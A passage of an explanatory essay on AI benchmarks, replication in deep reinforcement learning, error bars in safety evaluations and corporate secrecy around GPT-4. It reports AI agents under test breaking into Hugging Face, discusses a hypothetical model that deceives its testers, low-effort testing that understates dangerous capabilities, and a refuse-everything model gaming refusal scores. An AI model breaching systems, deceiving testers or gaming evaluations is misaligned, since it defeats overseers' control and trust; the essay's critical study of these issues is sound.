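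### What a new test set showed

The most common criticism of benchmarks is that researchers overfit to them, adjusting their methods to the same test set for years until the methods work well on that set and little else. Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target, predicts a similar result.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this directly in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). (Recht is Rahimi's co-author from the alchemy speech.) They built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures from the same website and roughly the same years, and hired online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Then they ran dozens of existing models on the new test set.

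Top-1 accuracy, which counts only a program's first guess, fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model on the old set dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, and AlexNet from 56.5 to 44.0. When programs were allowed five guesses, the best model of 2018 lost six points, which the researchers equate to about five years of progress.

They split the change in error into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

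L is a model's error, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the larger pools of images they were drawn from. The first bracket is the effect of tuning models to the old test set. The second is any difference in difficulty between the pools. The last is random sampling error, which, with 10,000 photographs, was far too small to explain the drop.

It takes a long series of models to tell whether tuning or difficulty caused the drop in accuracy. Later models had more years of tuning behind them, so if tuning were the cause, they should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than earlier ones. Accuracy on the new set was close to 1.11 times accuracy on the old set, minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old set corresponded to a little more than a point on the new one. The order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs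 were slightly harder, and they could recover the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest ones.

This is a strong defense of the contest, especially because researchers had not followed its rules. Most papers had developed and tested their models on the same published images. Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, writes that under the rules of statistics test sets should be locked in a vault, but researchers put them on the internet. Benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." In another experiment he describes, researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web pictures, making it as unlike ImageNet as they could except in size. They trained the main model designs of the period on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

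Hardt concludes that benchmarks are useful to science mainly for their rankings, because the scores don't carry over even between similar datasets. A researcher choosing between two designs needs only the ranking.

He doubts that the rankings are as stable for language models. These models train on much of the internet, so a weaker model may score higher than a stronger one because it has seen more material resembling the test. Benchmarks for language models also combine many tasks into one ranking. As in an election with many candidates, adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. And where models match or exceed the people grading them, researchers use other models as judges, which tend to favor their own output.

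### Too many attempts

Researchers who run contests judge cheating mainly by how many tries a team takes. ImageNet's organizers allowed two submissions a week to the server that held the test answers. With enough attempts, a team can pick out the version that happens to suit the hidden photographs. In May 2015 the Chinese company Baidu reported a top-5 error of 4.58 percent, just ahead of the 4.82 percent Google had reached using batch normalization. The organizers announced in June that Baidu's team had used at least 30 accounts to submit about 200 times in under six months. They did not accuse Baidu of inventing a result, but they barred the team for a year. Baidu apologized and dismissed the team's leader.

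Ten years later the leaderboard that mattered most was Chatbot Arena, which has no fixed test set. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical model converts the votes into ratings R, such that the chance of model A beating model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the time.

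Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on two million of these contests. They found that the Arena let companies test unreleased models under false names and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released its Llama 4 models. If each variant's rating depends partly on luck, the highest of the 27 will on average overstate that variant's quality. Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

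LMArena, which runs the Arena, disputed most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that the scores of the two identical copies differed by no more than the stated margin of error. It estimated that 50 private tests would add about 11 points, and that this gain would shrink to zero as new votes came in. Singh and colleagues' much larger estimate came from a simulation, and LMArena objected that the estimate's size depended on a spread the researchers had chosen. The objection has force because the paper gives the gain as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, as the paper discloses.

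But LMArena's 11 points account only for luck. A company with 27 different variants can also choose the one whose style visitors prefer. LMArena counts that as a real improvement, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is fair if visitors vote for what makes a model good. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on Arena data more than doubled its win rate on a test built to resemble the Arena, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that this test is not the Arena itself, since it uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge.

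Llama 4 is an extreme case of this kind of selection. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that Maverick, one of the new models, went straight to second place on the Arena. The version there was not the one Meta had released to the public. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that LMArena was changing its rules. Meta had labeled the model "Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. A Meta vice president denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on the benchmarks.

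LeCun was blunter in an interview summarized in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. By his account, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organization. LeCun had had little to do with Llama since its first version and was leaving Meta on poor terms, so his account may not be impartial or fully informed.

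Baidu evaded a written limit, but Meta's private tests seem to have broken no rule. Singh and colleagues proposed capping private variants at perhaps three at a time and publishing every score. LMArena agreed to a milder rule, under which the score of a developer that has tested more than ten variants in parallel will be labeled "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in.

Benchmarks also lose their value over time without anyone breaking a rule. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs and feature requests from open-source software projects, and a model passes an item if its code changes pass the project's automated tests. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024 by having programmers remove defective items, and it became the standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said that the benchmark was no longer useful.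 Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. One successor is FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026. It grades a change by whether the project's maintainer would accept it, and the best model in Anthropic's comparison that November scored 49.1 percent.

OpenAI deserves some credit for retiring a test on which its own models did well. Still, Lotfi and colleagues observe that when models reach the top of a benchmark, researchers usually build a harder one and seldom ask whether a leaderboard was the right way to judge.

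### Giving safety a score

AI developers can still put safety first. Power companies track their output as closely as any laboratory tracks a leaderboard, and INSAG still expected plant managers to give up output when safety required it. But plant managers control most of what their staff are rewarded for. If an AI developer's management stopped paying bonuses for benchmark results, its researchers would still need those results to publish conference papers and get their next job.

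Benchmark scores also matter to management. Hardt notes that chief executives recite their models' exam scores to shareholders. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examined the benchmarks that developers choose to highlight and concluded that they serve market positioning more than scientific measurement. Results on many of these benchmarks are presented as progress toward general intelligence, although the benchmarks test mostly mathematics and science.

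One obvious remedy is to rank models on safety too. Researchers have built benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, and how often a model refuses dangerous requests. If people work on whatever leaderboards measure, this should at least get them working on safety. A shared test can also expose false claims, as Highleyman's punch cards did. A developer that calls its model safe based on private tests is in much the same position as the laboratories of 1960.

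Lotfi and colleagues think safety benchmarks may repeat the problem they were meant to fix. Whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who is grading, but whether a model is aligned with human values, they argue, depends on standards that people have to work out and will keep disputing. Decades of use gave researchers some confidence that a better capability score meant a better system. Nobody has shown this for safety scores, yet developers are already training models to improve them. The flaw is easy to see in the refusal rate, since a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score but is useless. Lotfi and colleagues add that benchmarks are now entering AI regulation, where a poor measure will be much harder to replace.

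The argument is convincing for values but much less so for dangerous abilities, because whether a model can break into a computer network is about as factual a question as whether there is a bird in a picture. However, tests of dangerous abilities have the opposite weakness to ordinary leaderboards. Rivals on a leaderboard have every reason to push their scores as high as possible, but no developer moves up a ranking by showing that its own model is more dangerous than it looked. A developer would usually prefer a low score on these tests, and the easiest way to get one is to test without much effort.

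How a developer uses a safety score matters as much as what the score measures. Suppose C is a model's capability score and S its safety score. A leaderboard that combines them ranks models by something like C + λS, where λ is the weight given to safety. A large enough gain in capability can then offset any loss of safety, however high λ is. Under INSAG's "overriding priority", a developer would instead maximize C only among models whose S is at least some minimum s₀. Orr and Kang warn that competition may absorb measures of ethics and safety, and a combined ranking would make safety one more part of the score on which developers compete.

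But the minimum has to be an absolute score, and Recht and colleagues found absolute scores unreliable. They also rebuilt the test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes. The best model's accuracy fell from 98.4 percent on the old pictures to 95.5 percent on the new ones. It still ranked first, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 percent. If these had been dangerous requests and the error limit 2 percent, the model would have passed the old test and failed the new one.

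## Deep reinforcement learning's replication problem: missing error bars and unreported failures

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning found that rerunning the same programs could change how their algorithms ranked. By contrast, when Recht and colleagues tested existing image classifiers on new photographs, the scores fell but the ranking hardly changed.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. The method became famous in the 2010s for playing Atari games and Go, and AI developers now use it to post-train language models.

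Training depends heavily on chance. The network's settings start at random values, the agent tries random actions, and the simulated world may vary too. The computer generates this randomness from a starting number called a seed. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can end very differently.

### Ten runs of one algorithm

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained an agent ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged figure that earns reward by running. They used an algorithm called TRPO, which limits how much each update can change the agent's behavior. The ten runs differed only in their random seeds. The researchers divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages were far apart, and a t-test, the standard check on whether chance could explain such a gap, gave p = 0.0016.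 Anyone who saw the two curves without labels would have concluded that one algorithm was clearly better.

That p-value means chance alone should produce so large a gap about once in 600 comparisons, yet chance was the only cause here. Henderson's group may have hit on a rare accident, but more likely the test doesn't suit such data, because they applied it along the whole training curve, where each point depends heavily on the one before. So significance tests don't fully solve the problem, at least with five runs per side.

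Five runs was normal at the time. Henderson and colleagues list seven well-known papers, most of which averaged their results over three to five runs. One of the seven reported only its top five runs, and another only its top two or three. With five runs of each method, a difference must be about one and a half standard deviations to be significant in an ordinary t-test. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) addressed the question in its title because of Henderson's result.

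Results varied with the implementation and the task as well as the random seed. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of the algorithm TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same settings, and the average rewards were 1,939, 834 and 205. A researcher could have made a competing method look weak just by choosing which implementation to run. The choice of task mattered as much. Another algorithm, DDPG, was the best of four on HalfCheetah and the worst on three other tasks. On one of those three, a competing algorithm beat DDPG by 44 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 81 percent worse to 112 percent better.

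### Older methods, retuned

Every method has settings that researchers choose, such as the size of each training step, and searching for good values is called tuning. A new method's inventors tend to tune it more than the older methods they compare it with, because they know it best and want it to win.

Several groups have tuned older methods as carefully as newer ones and compared the results. In 2017 Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom used a large automated search to tune several language model designs. The LSTM, a design from the 1990s, outperformed the more recent ones. In 2019 Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach examined 18 neural methods for recommending products or films, all presented at leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple older methods, once tuned, often beat six of those seven, and the seventh did not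 consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes two further cases. In 2021 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues re-examined more than 16 prominent publications in deep reinforcement learning, some of them six years old, and concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their inventors had reported. More recently, a researcher found that a new training method had beaten the popular Adam method only because the new method's inventors had tuned Adam badly. He described this on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it, saying that the research community would not value one.

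Readers can seldom check the tuning. *Perspective of Software Engineering Researchers on Machine Learning Practices* (Mojica-Hanke, Palacio and colleagues, 2024) examined 195 articles that apply machine learning to software engineering. Researchers in that field call tuning good practice, but at most a fifth of the articles reported it.

The steady rankings on ImageNet are good evidence that most progress in machine learning is real, and these studies don't show otherwise. Retuning studies are also subject to the bias they expose, since a study that confirms a new method's reported results is less interesting to publish.

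### How failures drop out

Positive-results bias is the tendency to publish successes and leave failures unreported. It can arise without any dishonesty, and it can be large. If the results of repeated runs follow a bell curve, the best of 20 lies on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. For a method that averages 2,000 points with a standard deviation of 500, the best of 20 runs would score about 2,930 on average.

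Unequal tuning has the same effect. If one of two identical methods gets 20 tries and the other gets three, the best of the 20 will on average lie about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of the three about 0.85. The method with more tries will therefore seem better by about one standard deviation, or 500 points in this example. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers can make this mistake unknowingly when they choose which seeds to report.

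Picking the best of several runs inflates safety scores, as it does reinforcement learning results. If a developer trains 20 variants of a model and keeps the one that does best on a safety test, that score will overstate how safe the variant is. Testing the chosen variant again on new questions removes the error and costs little compared with training.

Researchers have good reason to report their best run. Trosten, in *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, calls beating every competitor on the standard benchmarks "a golden ticket to publication". He argues that picking the best run makes comparisons unfair even if everybody does it, because people do it to different degrees. He concedes that many researchers lack the time and computers for repeated runs.

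Researchers also have few places to report a failed replication. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, most large machine learning conferences have no way to attach a correction to a published paper, and nobody can compel its authors to withdraw it. Researchers who fail to reproduce a famous result can stay silent, post on social media, or write for a smaller venue. One critique in the online journal Distill has about 2 percent as many citations as the paper it criticized. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they rely partly on anecdote and personal experience, because hardly anyone has studied what happens to such critiques.

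### Counting error bars

An error bar shows how far a result might move if someone repeated the measurement. For a test with n questions and a score of p, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95 percent confidence interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 × SE. A model that gets 70 percent on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points, so its interval is 70 plus or minus 4. If a rival gets 73 percent on the same questions, the lead could easily be luck.

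The true uncertainty is often larger. Reading tests include several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. On one such test, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. But comparing two models question by question usually narrows the interval for the difference between them, because both tend to get the same questions wrong.

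Reporting uncertainty is introductory statistics, yet most papers don't do it. Trosten read ten highly cited computer vision papers from 2016 to 2020, a small sample with one reader, and found no measures of uncertainty or statistical tests, although seven of the papers had public code. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, this doesn't mean that every reported difference is noise, but readers can't tell which ones are.

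Developers' own figures are even harder to check. For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5 percent of cases, the public record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside parties supplied 16.6 percent of these settings and the developers none. The study covered only public information, so developers may well have the missing details in their files.

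Safety tests get somewhat more care, but not consistently. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's safety testing. All three covered a test of whether the model could help with laboratory work on viruses. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro gave labeled confidence intervals for the results. OpenAI's card for o3 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 did not, although Miller worked at Anthropic and had published his advice six months before Opus 4 came out. None of the three cards stated concretely what result would have changed the developer's conclusion about danger.

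The virology test also shows that error bars can't correct for the choice of test format. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on an easier format, in which the model picks a single answer. The equal scores suggested no new danger. When the test's makers ran the harder format they recommend, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. An error bar on the 59 percent would have described the uncertainty in the easier test but would not have revealed the improvement.

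By 2026 error bars had become more common in developers' announcements. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo welcomes this but complains that most show one standard error either side, often without a label. Such a bar has only about a 68 percent chance of covering the true value, but readers tend to treat it as nearly certain to. For the model with 70 percent on 500 questions, it would run from 68 to 72, while a 95 percent interval would run from 66 to 74. The one chart Arawjo found with clearly labeled 95 percent intervals came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Outsiders also still can't repeat many of the tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that this was true of several of the card's strongest results, though it called the practice common in the industry and credited Anthropic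 with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google on some points.

### What an average hides

A missing error bar is a bigger problem for safety than for most purposes, where it may only lead someone to pick the second-best method. In safety, the worst results matter more than the typical ones. Suppose one program for controlling a robot scores 100 on every run, while another scores 103 on 999 runs out of 1,000 and on the remaining run drives into a wall and scores zero. The second program has the higher average, 102.9, but a researcher who tests it ten times has about a 1 percent chance of seeing the crash.

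Even a model that refuses all 300 dangerous requests in a test could still have a failure rate near 1 percent. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of it refusing all 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. At a 1 percent failure rate, a million such requests would produce 10,000 failures. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

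The calculation is also valid only if the test requests are a fair sample of the requests the model will get. People who want a model to misbehave keep trying until something works and then tell others, so a failure rate of 1 percent may be little better against them than a rate of 50 percent.

Two models can also fail equally often but need different remedies. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of language models averaged about 83 percent. On one set, the models were fairly consistent when a question was repeated, and their errors were more concentrated on particular questions. On the other, they were more likely to get a question right once and wrong the next time. The average score doesn't distinguish these patterns. If the questions were dangerous requests, the first pattern would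 point to topics that need better safeguards, while the second would mean that a user who is refused may get an answer by asking again.

The institute also distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly on the wider set. A safety claim is nearly always about the wider set, not just the 300 requests in the test.

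### What the reforms have achieved

Joelle Pineau, one of Henderson's co-authors, started a reproducibility challenge in 2018 that invited researchers to repeat published results. She also led a NeurIPS conference effort that introduced a checklist and encouraged people to submit code. About three quarters of the papers accepted in 2019 came with code, up from about half the year before. This makes cases like the three versions of TRPO easier to spot, but readers can't tell from a successful method's code how many unsuccessful ones came before it.

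The checklist now includes a question about whether a paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance, which researchers answer using their own judgment. For *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, the researchers answered that they had included error bars where these made sense and omitted them where they didn't or where they would clutter the plots. This may be quite reasonable for that paper, but a question that researchers can answer this way will not by itself change what they publish.

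In 2020, researchers founded two workshops for failures, one on negative results in language processing and another called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" Both carry less prestige than the main conferences. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore proposed, in NeurIPS's track for position papers, that the leading conferences create a track for refutations and critiques with the same standing as their other tracks. They preferred "refutations and critiques" to "reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and still not support the conclusions drawn from it. NeurIPS has since moved partway toward this proposal, announcing in *MLRC 2026* that Pineau's challenge would become an official track at the 2026 conference after eight years outside the main program.

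Guidance on statistics is now plentiful, but most of it is voluntary. When the US standards institute asked for public comment on draft guidance in 2026, it acknowledged in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Guidance also can't change the fact that frontier developers usually have only one run of pretraining, their most expensive step. No developer will repeat the whole run with ten seeds to see how much the results vary, though developers can repeat parts of post-training and run the tests many times.

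### Failed runs and near misses

In one respect, machine learning already has the blame-free reporting that INSAG wanted. Everyone expects most variants to fail, and they do, so an engineer whose run collapses overnight has no reason to be ashamed, which a reactor operator would find hard to imagine.

Schaeffer and colleagues say that researchers rarely withdraw a paper even after acknowledging an error, and that junior researchers who can't reproduce a famous laboratory's work may doubt themselves or face unfair criticism. A refutations track would help correct the record, but it could make errors more embarrassing because it invites people to expose others' mistakes. Its proposers want researchers to submit critiques of their own work too. American aviation takes a gentler approach, letting pilots report their own near misses in confidence to NASA, which has no power over their licenses.

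Fear of blame is probably a smaller obstacle to reporting failures than lack of credit. The researcher who found the badly tuned comparison with Adam wasn't afraid to say so, but he expected no credit for writing it up. A blame-free policy doesn't help someone in that position, so a research organization that adopts one would also need to reward the report in some way.

Learning from near misses requires a record of them, and companies are better at keeping one than conferences are. Engineers who train large models commonly use software that saves the settings and measurements of every run, in case they need to resume it or work out why it failed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends saving enough to rerun every seed, because "a single lucky seed is not evidence". Few such records are public. A well-known exception is the logbook that Meta released in 2022 for its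 OPT-175B language model, in which engineers noted crashes, restarts and changes of settings over about two months. Hardware failures alone forced at least 35 manual restarts.

A developer with saved copies of a model can go back to the moment before things went wrong and run it again, which a plant's staff can't do. If a finished model turns out to lie to its users, the developer can test the earlier copies to find out when the lying began. Although the field leaves its failures out of published papers, developers may be well equipped in this respect to learn from them internally.

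But a log contains only what somebody decided to measure. When OpenAI's researchers accidentally reversed the sign of a reward, a chart of that reward would presumably have shown the run going well. Henderson and colleagues describe a simulated swimmer that can earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing, more than some algorithms averaged on that task, and they recommend watching the agent as well as reading its score. A person has to look at the behavior and recognize it as a warning. In most failed runs, the agent is just bad at the task, and a developer that treated each of them as a near miss would soon stop reading the reports.

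The runs worth reporting are those in which a model scored well but behaved badly in a way that could matter later. Teams also have the most to lose by reporting these runs, because the model may be the one they hoped to release. Suppose that one of ten post-training runs produces a model that deceives its testers, and the team discards it and releases one of the other nine. The released model may be fine, but the team will probably use much the same recipe for the next model, and that recipe has produced deception once in ten tries. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1 percent to over 40 percent.

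## The GPT-4 report: scientific norms under company secrecy

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a technical report of about a hundred pages. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a transformer, the standard network design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then refined with human feedback. It contains almost nothing else about how OpenAI built the model. The company withheld the model's size and details of its hardware, computation, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

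Three years before the GPT-4 report, OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had given the model's parameter count, 175 billion, and the sources of its training text. In *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), researchers working on security complained that the GPT-4 report left out almost everything needed to understand the architecture. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was a more pressing reason than safety for withholding details, though he expected safety to become more important.

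Much of the GPT-4 report discloses the model's failures, including dangerous answers that early versions gave to outside testers. OpenAI also said it was committed to independent auditing and planned to share further details with third parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. These plans fall some way short of INSAG's independent oversight, because a regulator doesn't need the operator's invitation.

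### Merton's norms and Mitroff's counter-norms

In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that he thought governed science. One, which he called "communism", is that findings belong to the whole scientific community. Google researchers followed it when they published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on that design. Another norm, universalism, is that claims should be judged by impersonal criteria, regardless of who makes them. This is why many machine learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers.

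Merton used "disinterestedness" to mean that scientific institutions make it hard to profit from false claims, not that scientists are personally unselfish. ImageNet's organizers enforced this norm when they barred Baidu's team. Organized skepticism means that scientists test claims before accepting them, even claims from respected colleagues. Santurkar's group tested Google's explanation of batch normalization in this way.

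Merton called secrecy the antithesis of the first norm. By his standard, the GPT-4 report is hardly a scientific publication, although researchers have cited it thousands of times as one.

Ian Mitroff interviewed 42 scientists who studied the Apollo program's Moon rocks, and in 1974 he reported that they also valued the opposite of each norm. They kept results to themselves, judged claims by who had made them, pursued their own interests, and clung to theories against the evidence. Mitroff argued that these counter-norms were useful too. Secrecy gives a scientist time to check a result before announcing it, and a new idea may need a stubborn defender to get a fair test. LeCun and others defended neural networks in this way during the years when most of the field had given up on them.

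In 2007 Melissa Anderson, Brian Martinson and Raymond de Vries published a survey of 3,247 American scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health. Most endorsed Merton's norms, but they reported following them somewhat less than they endorsed them, and they thought their colleagues mostly followed the counter-norms. People tend to judge their own conduct kindly, so actual behavior probably lies between how the scientists described themselves and how they described their colleagues. These were health researchers, and machine learning researchers may differ, but a scientist who believes that everyone else withholds results has a good reason to do the same.

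### Why companies publish at all

The economist Scott Stern considered two reasons why some companies publish research they could keep to themselves. Scientists may enjoy publishing, in which case they should accept lower pay for a job that allows it. Or publishing may give the company earlier access to other people's discoveries, which Stern called a ticket of admission. In that case, the company might share the gains with its scientists by paying them more.

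In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Stern asked biologists leaving postdoctoral posts about all their job offers and compared the offers each person received. Comparing the salaries of different scientists could hide a tradeoff between freedom and pay, because the best scientists get more of both. He reported that offers from companies that let scientists pursue and publish their own research paid about 25 percent less.

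The interviews for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* suggest that something similar was true of AI in 2016, though the interviewees were too few, and recruited through one another, so they can't show how common it was. Every interviewee working in industry still thought academic publication was important. They understood that companies allowed it in order to recruit other researchers and look cutting-edge. One company paid its researchers extra for publishing, and a researcher at a start-up described being able to publish as the "prize" if the business succeeded. An industry researcher said that laboratories could get a bad reputation for not publishing quickly or openly enough. Apple was the usual example, since people took its silence as a sign that its research hadn't got very far. At the end of 2016, Apple announced that its researchers could publish.

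These are all reasons to publish successes. A company that wants to recruit people and look advanced has little reason to describe a model that went wrong, and machine learning conferences do not make up for this, because they mostly leave failed runs unpublished too. The reasons are also commercial, so they weaken when a company's secrets become more valuable than the goodwill it gains by publishing. In 2016 an AI company might have allowed a paper to avoid losing a good researcher, but by 2023 the same decision might have lost it its lead.

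### Tighter rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and had added layers of approval. One researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now. Another person said the company had blocked a paper because it made Google's Gemini model look less capable or less safe than its rivals. Google DeepMind said it had updated its policies to preserve its teams' ability to publish.

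Some researchers left OpenAI partly over constraints on publishing. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for advanced AI, wrote when he resigned in October 2024 that the constraints had become too much for him. He thought some constraints were reasonable in industry and had helped write OpenAI's own. Wired reported in December 2025 that the economist Tom Cunningham had left after telling colleagues that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI replied that it had expanded the scope of its economic research.

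These accounts come from a few people, most of whom had left or spoke anonymously. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academic researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, covers more companies. It scores each developer's disclosures about its main model on roughly 100 yes-or-no questions. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), the entry on GPT-4 in the May 2024 edition, shows how the scoring works. To earn the point for data size, OpenAI had to give a figure to one significant digit, such as four trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It got zero, and the entry quotes the secrecy passage from the GPT-4 report to justify the score.

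The index's average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. In that last edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may come from changes in the questions and in the companies covered, but the fall is consistent with what the researchers described. The index measures disclosure, so a developer could score well by disclosing everything about a dangerous model.

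### The safety case for secrecy

OpenAI's safety reason for secrecy is serious. A paper that explains how to train a model to find software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. Details of how a company stores and protects a trained model's files would help a thief copy them, and the thief could then retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Publishing a better training method may also let a less careful developer catch up.

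But without the details, nobody outside the company can check its claims about the model. Outsiders could not run an experiment on GPT-4's training like the one Santurkar's group used to test Google's account of batch normalization, which was possible because Google had published the method. Secrecy can also keep a warning from the people who need it. The staff at Chernobyl, for example, never learned what had caused the 1975 accident at Leningrad.

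OpenAI cited both competition and safety, which are reasons to withhold much the same information, so an outsider often can't tell which one decided a particular case. If Google DeepMind blocked a paper because it made Gemini look less safe than a rival's model, the aim was probably not to prevent misuse, unless the paper also explained how to exploit the weakness. In such cases, the convention in computer security is for researchers to tell the software's maker about the flaw first and publish later, often after 90 days, so the secrecy ends on a known date.

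Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that developers share different types of information with different recipients. Developers would tell only the government how they build their models. They would report risks, harms, near misses and safeguards to the government, other developers and selected independent experts. A company could then report accidents without revealing its methods to competitors. Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap, since a method for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a large part of what makes it useful. They give no precise rule for such cases, which are probably the ones a developer would most want to keep secret.

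### Telling the public and telling colleagues

Someone inside a company who has bad news about a model can take it to colleagues, to a regulator or to the public. Confidentiality rules affect these three choices differently.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticizing the company and from revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, expected to give up shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and had his signature on them. OpenAI dropped the clause and released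 most former employees from it.

This mainly restricted what former staff could tell the public. It was effective because people who heard no criticism from former staff could not know that those staff had agreed not to criticize the company. In July 2024, whistleblowers also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could discourage staff from going to regulators. By then, a group of current and former OpenAI employees had published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". An analysis for the California Assembly cites the letter's complaint that AI companies have only "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks.

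The 2026 dispute was over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the beginning of October. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gave METR and another research group, Redwood Research, limited access to some of its internal records. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation.

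OpenAI said that three researchers it parted ways with had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The alleged recipient was an outside AI safety organization, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026).

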